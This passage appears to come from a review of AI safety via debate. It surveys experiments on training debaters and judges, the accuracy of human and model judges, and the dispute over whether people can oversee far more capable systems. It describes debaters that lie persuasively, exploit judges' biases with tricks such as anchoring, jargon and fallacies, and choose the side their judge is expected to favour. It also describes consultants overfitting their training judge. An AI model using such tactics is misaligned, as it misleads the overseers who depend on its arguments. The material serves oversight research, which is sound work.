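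The evidence is too weak to conclude that this result carries over to reinforcement learning. If it did, developers could train the generator against a critic that never learns, which would be simpler and more stable than self-play. The researchers say that their method can't detect small benefits from a better critic, and that the questions may have been too easy to need one. They also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so a critic would announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and find a real one only after the judge had stopped trusting it.

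The results also varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, better critiques helped because some contained a worked counterexample. On another question, no critique in the pool contained one, and selection made the results worse. In the three-number model, selection raises *f*, the chance of presenting a real flaw, only if a critique in the pool identifies the flaw. Otherwise, selection picks the most convincing bluff and raises *s*.

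One of the group's examples of success relies on a critique that contains an error. The question asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The generator had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it fitted the one worked case in the problem. A weak critique tested two arms of length one, got 6, which agrees with the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique got 4 for the same case, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct number is 5, because one step reaches the end of an arm and crossing from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The formula is wrong, as the stronger critique claimed, but so is the critique's counterexample. The selection process had picked a critique that convinced the judge, and the verdict happened to be right.

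A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests another reason selection added so little. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, probably because it evened out chance differences between them. Picking the most damaging critique helped very little beyond that, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

### Learning from pairs of speeches

Best-of-N can only choose among things the model would already write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the model itself, using pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. Standard DPO trains the model to increase

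log σ( β [ log π(*y*₁ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₁ | *x*) − log π(*y*₂ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₂ | *x*) ] ).

Here *y*₁ is the better text, *y*₂ is the worse one, and π₀ is the model before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training makes the better text more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was under π₀. The constant β controls how close the model stays to π₀.

Arnesen and colleagues had to adapt this method because each speech is only part of a debate, in which each side speaks twice. One debater wrote two opening speeches, then two closing speeches to follow each opening, which made four debates for the judge to score. A closing speech received the score of its debate, and an opening speech received the average score of the two debates that followed from it. Each round produced three pairs of speeches to learn from.

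They also made use of how confident the judge was. Standard DPO treats a speech that barely beat its rival like one that crushed it. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the model towards a target preference of

σ( γ [*C*₁ − *C*₂] ),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's side after each speech. With their setting of γ = 7, confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of about 0.80, while 61% and 60% give about 0.52, which hardly favours either speech. A small extra term in the training objective rewarded the model for imitating the better speech.

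They compared this with two other graded rewards, the logarithm of the confidence and the log-odds. Under the log-odds reward, going from 50% to 90% is worth the same as going from 90% to about 99%. Models trained on either of these won 67 to 71% of debates against a model trained with standard DPO, but only 41 to 42% against the model trained on plain confidence. Training on graded verdicts therefore produced better debaters than training on win-or-lose verdicts, at least according to the same judge.

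### The first gain in judge accuracy from training

Before Arnesen and colleagues' study, researchers had improved debaters by selecting arguments, but nobody had shown that training models to win made a judge more accurate. Anthropic had trained debaters by self-play in 2023 without a significant gain. Arnesen's team used the harder questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Khan's study, and again hid the story from the judge. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. In a debate about why a family was travelling through space, one side quoted a character's plan to build a community on a new planet. The other quoted the grandfather's complaint that his relatives were waiting to inherit his hundred million dollars.

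The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, needed training first because it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed too readily with a lone consultant (72% of the time). Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts and confidence ratings from 851 debates and 760 consultancies in earlier studies, but not on any debates from their own models. About a tenth of the human verdicts were wrong. The researchers then measured the judge's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names, because these were better calibrated than the percentages it wrote. (A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.)

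The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then went through two rounds of the adapted DPO, each adding 7,512 pairs. On 433 test questions, the fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against the other versions, compared with 31% for the debater trained only by imitation. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

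For comparison, the researchers trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The judge's agreement with them rose from 36% to about 50%, but its accuracy did not improve. The researchers also tested two stronger forms of consultancy. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately and the program averages the scores. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

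| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over models at different stages of training. A question counts as easier if the debater trained only by imitation chose to defend the correct answer when it had the choice, which happened 66% of the time. Debate training improved accuracy on both easier and harder questions, so the gain didn't come only from the easier ones.

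Of the nine-point gap between debate and single consultancy, seven points came from the judge hearing both sides and at most two from debaters answering each other. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, produced verdicts just as accurate as debates with two. This fits poorly with the original theory that debate works because one side refutes the other's lies. The 8-billion-parameter models may have been poor at refuting each other, or a question about a story may rarely take more than the right quotation to answer.

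Having an opponent during training still seems to have been useful. The trained debaters quoted about twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultants quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both kinds of model with GPT-4o as the judge, which had played no part in the training. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, and the correlation between their win rates was 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained against.

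The 4-point gain is small and comes from one reading task in which the judge was weaker only because it couldn't see the story. The rewards didn't depend on knowing the correct answer, but the researchers needed to know it when assigning sides, to make sure that one debater was right.

### Arguing for what the model believes

When a study assigns sides, a debater may believe the "wrong" answer it has to defend, and then it isn't lying in the ordinary sense. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate what a model argues from what it believes. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions without agreed correct answers. They asked each question five times, then again in different words, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. All four models gave stable answers to 145 of the 300 questions, and they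 then debated those 145 with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the position they believed. This supports letting debaters choose their answer, because a model that argues best for what it believes will get more reward for saying it. But Haiku may have been persuaded because it already shared the debaters' opinions, since models from different companies often give similar answers to moral questions. The study involved no training and had no correct answers to check against, so it can't show whether the advantage would last through training or whether it leads to the truth.

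The same study found a problem with letting models choose which side to argue. Before choosing, each debater read a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues wrote to conflict with the debater's own view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that its judge was vindictive. The models tended to pick the side they expected the judge to like, and reinforcement learning would encourage this habit whenever it helped them win. Another model, GPT-5, compared arguments outside the debates and rated those written against a model's own belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards these qualities could therefore favour a debater that is arguing against its own belief.

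### Cycles, speaking order and risk

Irving and colleagues suggest having each debater also play against opponents saved earlier in training, some of which still lie, to break the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, and later versions did well without one. Assigning sides gives some protection, since one debater always has to defend the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues also kept the pairs from their first round in the data for the second, which would have helped the model remember how to answer its earlier opponents. Kenton and colleagues used updates four times smaller for debate than for single-player training, to keep the two roles stable.

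Speaking order can also decide debates. In Carro's experiments, the second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said, but the first can't answer the second's last speech. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar advantage for their critic, which sees the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. They had to limit critique length to keep the critic from winning almost every debate.

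A modest advantage for one side does little harm if the program compares critiques only with critiques and solutions only with solutions, because subtracting each group's average removes the advantage. It is a bigger problem when one side nearly always wins. For example, if every solution to a question earns close to 0, the generator can't learn which of them was better.

Irving and colleagues propose three ways to offset the advantage one debater can get from the speaking order. Both debaters can speak at the same time, as in Arnesen's experiment, but then neither can answer what the other says in that turn, and the game may be harder to learn. They can debate each question twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, where the player who moves second gets them. This requires a judge that gives scores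 instead of only naming a winner, although the average of several noisy votes can serve as a score.

Scores also help with the last problem. A debater that expects to lose has a reason to gamble. Suppose a sensible argument would leave the judge 40% confident in its side, while a wild accusation has a 30% chance of raising that to 80% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 10%. If the debater needs more than 50% to win, the sensible argument always loses and the accusation wins 30% of the time. If the reward is the judge's confidence, the sensible argument gets 0.40 and the accusation gets 0.31 on average, so the debater does better with the sensible argument. Irving and colleagues point out that some gambles are useful, because a losing debater may look for a subtle argument that turns out to be right. Graded rewards still give debaters a reason to try these gambles when they are promising enough.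 They don't discourage misleading arguments that raise the judge's confidence on average, which only a better opponent or judge can discourage.

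## What human judges contribute and where they err

When one expert argues for an answer, the listener has to think of the objections. That is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject, and people rarely look for objections to an answer they already like. In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for winning, so it should raise the most damaging objection, and the judge only has to evaluate that objection.

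A debate can also narrow the question a judge has to settle. Two debaters might start out disagreeing about why a character in a long story betrayed a friend, and end up disagreeing about what one sentence means, and the judge can read that sentence. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell describe a judge this would help, who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. They also describe a biased judge who will correct the bias once somebody points it out.

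The judge can also infer that a claim is probably true when a capable opponent leaves it unchallenged, provided the claim would be easy to refute if it were false. The judge can't make the same inference about a lone expert's claims, because nobody had a reason to attack them.

Debate won't help every judge. Irving and Askell imagine one who happily accepts misleading evidence for a prejudice and ignores arguments against it. Debaters trained on that person's verdicts would learn to supply more of the same evidence, and their opponents would gain nothing by objecting. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may improve the verdicts of people above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of people below it. They call this an intuition and add that the threshold could differ widely from question to question. They didn't know whether most people are above or below it, so they asked social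 scientists to find out.

### Experiments with human debaters

Language models couldn't hold a real debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play every role. They had already tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, about whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal, the lay judges believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The experimenters had kept interaction with the judges to a minimum, so the honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout.

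The first formal studies were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues published two in 2022, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Both used hard questions from QuALITY, with judges who couldn't read the whole story.

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first positive result with people on a realistic task in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They also used QuALITY, and kept only hard questions that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including twelve members of New York University's debate team. The two debaters could read the story, and each defended one of two answers. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge and the debaters took turns. Debaters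 could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to end the debate.

The judge's score for a debate was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. A judge who says 95% scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, so it pays to admit doubt. Raising the correct answer from 80% to 90% gains 0.17, which is worth about three more rounds.

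Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a difference this large would arise about one time in 25. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues think a consultant has to rely on quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it. That would be an example of the inference from silence, but the experiment had no condition that isolated it, such as one with quotations but no arguments.

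The comparison has other weak points. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when some of the participants had changed. They used partial controls to check whether this affected the results. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its own quotations and was poor at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. By comparison, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

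The judges in Michael's study could ask questions and continue a debate for as long as it seemed worthwhile, and many of the debaters had competed for years. Any of these factors could explain why debate helped in this study but not in the shorter debates of 2022. The researchers' analysis of wrong verdicts suggests that at least the length of the debates mattered.

| What went wrong | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
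|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The liar played to a mistaken intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The debaters didn't answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

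Judging by the reported percentages, the analysis covers only 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, and a wrong verdict can have several causes. Half the failures in consultancy came from missing evidence that an opponent would have had good reason to mention. In debates, the most common failure was that the honest debater overlooked their best evidence. More skilled debaters would make this mistake less often, though greater skill at lying might cause other errors. As far as the researchers could tell from reading the debates, rhetoric caused only two of the 24 wrong verdicts.

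### Judges who start with an opinion

The stories in Michael's study were fiction, so the judges had no reason to favour either answer. In 91% of the debates, their initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%. People who judge questions about medicine or politics usually have a view already and may keep it whatever the debaters say.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream beliefs and people with sceptical ones to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each person judged several debates. Debate improved the judges' accuracy and worked better than consultancy. Models instructed to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than both the human judges and models without those instructions.

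In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each person only one debate, so that nothing could carry over from an earlier one. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each, they wrote a true general belief, a false one, and ten pairs of narrower statements that go with them. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to think that American policy in the 1970s encouraged exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

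Roughly half the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one. Each judge chose one of two narrower statements, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had written the debates in three turns of up to 100 words per side. One copy always defended the false statement. The judges knew less about the subject than the model did, but the researchers didn't hide any text from them.

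| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | Number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 92 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 89 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 127 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 105 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 80 |
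| Majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% | 72 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 72 |

The study had 507 participants. The last column gives the smallest numbers that reproduce the published percentages, and the five groups of individuals add up to 493. The researchers calculated the two votes afterwards from the answers of people who had judged alone or before a discussion, so they didn't recruit anyone for them.

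The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit of debate. This group started at 41%, while every other group of individuals started between 50% and 52%. If some of its members were guessing and had bad luck the first time, their accuracy would have moved towards 50% on a second guess even without a debate. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, which for 92 people is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Combining the three groups who read a debate and then answered the same question again gives a steadier estimate. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is roughly three standard errors above chance. A gain of about 10 points is still useful, especially as the people who questioned a consultant became more confident without becoming more accurate.

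Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, which isn't reliably above chance. This was close to the accuracy of people who answered the question they had read about, but the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 13 percentage points worse to 15 better.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief, to imitate people with prior beliefs. Under these instructions, debate raised GPT-4o from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, so the contrast in the paper's title is too sharp. The stronger models' training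 data probably already included the facts, and a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Models that kept a false belief may also have been following their instructions.

The questions were hard only because people didn't know the facts. None required a long chain of reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them. The study is therefore better evidence about correcting misinformation than about supervising difficult research.

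### Tricks of presentation

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to exploit the judge's psychology, whereas the debaters in the experiments above tried to win without that instruction. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and, for each, chose the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. One model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect. Each gave a speech laying out the facts, a speech making the accusation and a rebuttal. The human judges didn't read the stories.

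The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four tricks:

- anchoring, in which a debater changes where information appears so that the judge's first impression colours the rest
- verbosity, in which it adds length and an extra supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a straw man
- jargon, which makes an argument sound expert without adding anything to it

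Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, which used each of four tricks on each side in two versions. This made 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

To measure the effect, let *P*₁ be a side's chance of winning when it uses a trick and *P*₂ its chance when its opponent uses one. The shift is

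(*P*₁ − *P*₂)/2.

The average shift was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving a trick from one side to the other changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. Verbosity had the largest estimated shift (11.1 points), followed by anchoring (9.2), jargon (7.2) and fallacies (7.1). Too few people judged each kind of trick to establish its effect separately or to show that one worked better than another.

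One part of the design makes the tricks look stronger. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. The result therefore applies to tricks that had already worked on at least one model. Debaters in training would select their tricks in much the same way, so this filtering isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

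A more important limitation is that the opponent's speeches were written before the trick was added and never updated, so the opponent couldn't object to it. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how susceptible people are when nobody warns them, whereas debate relies on an opponent to warn them. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and 11% identified the trick. Those who identified the side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This hints that warnings would help, but the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, so some people may have named the side they had already decided against.

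These judges did little better than chance overall. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an effect of speaking order, but it could also mean that two of the four mysteries were harder, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two. In Carro's earlier debates between models, the second speaker had the advantage.

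### Can people learn to judge?

Irving and Askell compare judging with forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. Brief training improved ordinary forecasters for at least a year, and the best forecasters did even better in teams. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way.

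The judges' instructions are the easiest thing to change. A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after one round or as soon as they had changed their minds. A rule requiring one more round in either case would give the other side a chance to reply. Michael and colleagues dropped the 2018 instruction to punish every exposed lie because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story and said something false. Their judges usually voted against an obvious liar anyway.

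Telling judges what to look at might help too. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't show that the focus caused the difference, since some debates may have contained clearer physical evidence. Liu and colleagues also suggest borrowing checklists from the courts, where they have made judges' decisions more consistent. Greater consistency wouldn't necessarily make judges more accurate, though, because they could all make the same mistake.

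Hardly any research has properly tested whether practice and feedback help judges. Michael's judges learned the correct answer after every debate and could compare their scores on a leaderboard, but the study had no comparison group without this help. Liu's participants each had a practice round with immediate feedback but still did little better than chance.

Selecting good judges looks more promising. The two best judges in Michael's study were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of this could be luck. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, a given pair would get all 36 right about twice in a thousand attempts. But nineteen people form 171 pairs, and the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the results. To show that the two have a lasting skill, someone would have to test them again,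 as Tetlock did with his forecasters. Their skill would also have to carry over to new subjects, because debate is meant for questions that have no answer key to choose judges by. All of Michael's judges read science fiction, so his results don't show whether it would.

Researchers can also select verdicts instead of people. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers in which judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. That loss may be acceptable in training, since a small number of reliable rewards can be more useful than a large number of poor ones, provided the remaining questions aren't all easy.

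Panels are the remaining proposal. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite, says that a majority vote makes a group of independent judges more accurate than its members if each is right more than half the time. Three judges with accuracy *p* reach a correct majority with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges err independently and each is right with probability 0.61, Condorcet's jury theorem gives their majority a probability of about 0.66 of being right. If each is right with probability 0.40, the majority's probability is only 0.35, so voting makes a weak panel less accurate than a single member. Among the people whose answers Carro and colleagues pooled, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, majorities 62.5% and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%. Most of the 20-point rise in the weighted vote therefore came from reading the debate, and only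 about 4 points came from combining answers. The judges' errors may also not be independent, because people who share a misconception will be wrong together.

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed their debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, because judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In these panels, correct judges abandoned their answer more often than incorrect judges adopted the right one. Seven-judge panels drawn from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58% to 64%. For people, collecting separate verdicts and weighting them by confidence was cheaper than holding a meeting and worked at least as well.

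### People judging far more capable debaters

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for ninety minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. In *Transcript* (2026), gustaf's published record of the debate, Yudkowsky opens by saying that aligning superhuman systems is more or less beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, signals strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, better instructions and larger panels won't be enough to make human verdicts a safe training signal.

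The results above are compatible with pessimism about debate, because the liars in those experiments were students, or models that nobody had trained to fool these particular judges. Michael and colleagues concede that there may be winning dishonest strategies their debaters never found. A more capable debater would try more strategies, including some that no human experimenter would think to test. An equally capable opponent might see the deception at once, but would still have to explain the flaw in terms the judge can follow. If the lie is short and familiar while the correction takes a year of study to understand, the opponent's ability doesn't help. Training would then reward such lies, and nobody would have an answer key to expose them.

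Irving's earlier work suggests in reply that a capable critic should be able to lead the dispute to a step that the judge can check. Greater ability helps the critic as well as the liar. Michael's results fit this, since replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, although neither change is statistically significant. The judge can also decline to decide. Irving and Askell argue that when a question can't be settled, it is usually safe to do nothing, or to wait and gather more information. On this view, judges don't need to follow every argument as long as they recognize the ones they can't follow.

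So far, people have only partly met that condition. Judges in Michael's debates who were at least 95% confident were wrong 12% of the time, and judges in Carro's study who were at least 85% confident were wrong a quarter of the time. Debaters produced these mistakes without being trained on the judges' verdicts, and a debater rewarded for confident verdicts would have reason to look for more of them.

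Irving acknowledges a gap in the evidence for his side too. In an online comment, he writes that oversight experiments since the original proposal have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. He wants more studies with human participants, and test questions designed to elicit such arguments. To bear directly on the dispute with Yudkowsky, a study would also have to train debaters on human verdicts and let the honest debater respond to whatever tricks the other had learned, which Liu's honest debaters had no chance to do.

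## Training a model to stand in for the human judge

A person who takes ten minutes to judge a debate would need about 83 years of full-time work to judge a million. Debate training can require that many verdicts because the model writes several versions of a speech at every step, and each version needs a verdict. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that people judge only some of the debates, and that a model trained to predict their verdicts judge the rest. They took the idea from the reward models used in RLHF.

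The procedure has four steps:

1. People read a sample of debates and record who won, and sometimes how sure they are.
2. The developers fit a model to most of these verdicts and keep the rest for testing.
3. The learned judge decides the debates that the debaters train on.
4. From time to time, people and the learned judge decide the same debates, and the developers compare the verdicts.

When nobody knows the correct answers, this comparison is the main check on the learned judge, but the agreement rate is easy to misread. If two people agree on 85% of debates, a model that agrees with a person on 85% predicts verdicts about as well as a second person would. However, if the generator wins 85% of the debates, a model that always picks the generator gets the same score without reading them. An agreement rate of 85% measured on 400 shared debates also has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage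 points.

### Fitting the model to verdicts

Suppose the learned judge gives debater A a probability *p* of winning. Let *v* be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy

−[*v* ln *p* + (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The model can produce *p* directly, or it can give each side a score and compare them:

*p* = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B).

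This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The Elo system uses the same formula on a different scale to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning.

For example, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B give *p* = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training changes the gap between the scores in proportion to *v* − *p*, so the less probable the model rated a verdict, the more that verdict changes the gap. Here, a verdict for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, and a verdict for B narrows it in proportion to 0.69.

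Now suppose ten people read the same debate and seven choose A. The average loss is 0.69 if the model predicts a 50% chance of A, 0.61 if it predicts 70% and 0.76 if it predicts 90%. The minimum is at exactly 70%, so training pushes the model to predict the share of people who would side with A, which can differ from the probability that A is right. If A's case rests on a fallacy that seven readers in ten miss, a perfect predictor of human verdicts still gives A 0.7, and training rewards the debaters for using the fallacy.

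### Human verdicts, correct answers or neither

Researchers use "trained judge" for models that learned from different kinds of labels, and many model judges have had no training on debates. The table compares the options using an example debate in which A is wrong but persuades seven people in ten.

| Training target | Label for A in the example | Errors it passes on | Usable when nobody knows the answer? |
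|---|---|---|---|
| What people decided | 0.7 on average | Mistakes that many people share | Yes |
| The correct answer | 0 | Quirks of the questions and debaters in the training set | Only if the skill carries over from other questions |
| None (a model with instructions) | No label | Biases from earlier training, misread instructions | Yes |

Human verdicts contain both random errors and errors that most readers share. A model trained on thousands of verdicts can average out much of the random error, so it may end up more accurate than the people it learned from. Shared errors don't average out, because the model is trained to reproduce them as if they were correct. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, about a tenth of which were wrong, so it could have learned some errors of both kinds.

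Training the judge on correct answers keeps it from copying human mistakes. Khan and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on debates labeled with the correct answers. The judge learns which features of a debate correlate with the truth, but developers have to assume that these features still correlate with it on questions nobody can answer. The judge may also learn the answers to the training questions and ignore the debates.

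Anthropic tested for this in its debate update of autumn 2023, one of the first attempts to train a judge and debaters together. Both started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The researchers used QuALITY questions with two answers each, 1,586 for training and 500 for testing, and hid the story from the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with each other. The judge gives each of the letters A and B a raw score, called a logit. A debater's reward was the logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other, which is *s*_A − *s*_B in Bradley–Terry terms. On some of the debates, the researchers also trained the judge to name the correct answer.

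As a control, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without showing it any arguments.

| Training steps | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge could only memorise answers, which didn't help on new questions. The other judge's improvement of 4.6 points therefore came from reading arguments better, though with 500 test questions each figure has a standard error of up to about 2 points. Training also made the judge harder to mislead when one debater was stronger than the other. But the judge did not become more accurate as both debaters improved, which was the result the researchers most wanted.

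They named a shortage of tasks and data as the main obstacle. They also proposed a stricter test, which is to train the judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it, and see whether it leads debaters to correct answers on a task it wasn't trained on. A judge trained on correct answers would face this situation in real use, and the 2023 results don't cover it.

A model prompted to act as the judge needs no further training and is available for any question, but it can differ from the people it replaces in ways that nobody measures. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate and had mixed effects on models, so developers can't assume that a prompted model will react to a debate as a person would. Kenton and colleagues caution that the judge and debaters in their own experiment had similar architectures and training data, while a person supervising a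 superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

### What a judge of debates has to learn

An ordinary grader can look at an answer, compare it with what it knows, and ignore the explanation. A judge of debates usually knows less than the debaters, so it has to decide from the transcript. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debate narrows to four statements in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

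1. A construction called the free functor is "left adjoint" to another, called the forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. Nothing has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, and Alice denies the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows from the others and rule against her. Alice can't then reject one of the first three, because she has already committed to the fourth as the first mistake. A model that instead grades the claim by recalling whether free functors are unique will fail on claims that weren't in its training data.

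The judge also has to interpret silence. In the photograph game, Alice may state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can treat the colour as agreed. But silence doesn't always count as agreement. A debater who has exposed one false argument may ignore the rest, so the judge must penalise debaters for failing to answer an objection but not for leaving an opponent's other arguments unchallenged. Irving and colleagues expect people to find this hard when the exposed argument was dull and a more emotional one is still standing. A model trained on those people's verdicts would learn their mistakes. When a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated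 that confidence.

When a question is too hard to settle, the judge should reward a debater who admits this and can show why. On the vacation question, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge has to demand a justification for claims like Alice's, or debaters will learn to plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice that failure, but they might not notice if the judge accepted confident answers from debaters who should have admitted ignorance. The people who judge the sample also need the option to call a debate undecided, which a label that only records a winner doesn't give them. Anthropic's plan in 2023 allowed debates to end undecided for this reason.

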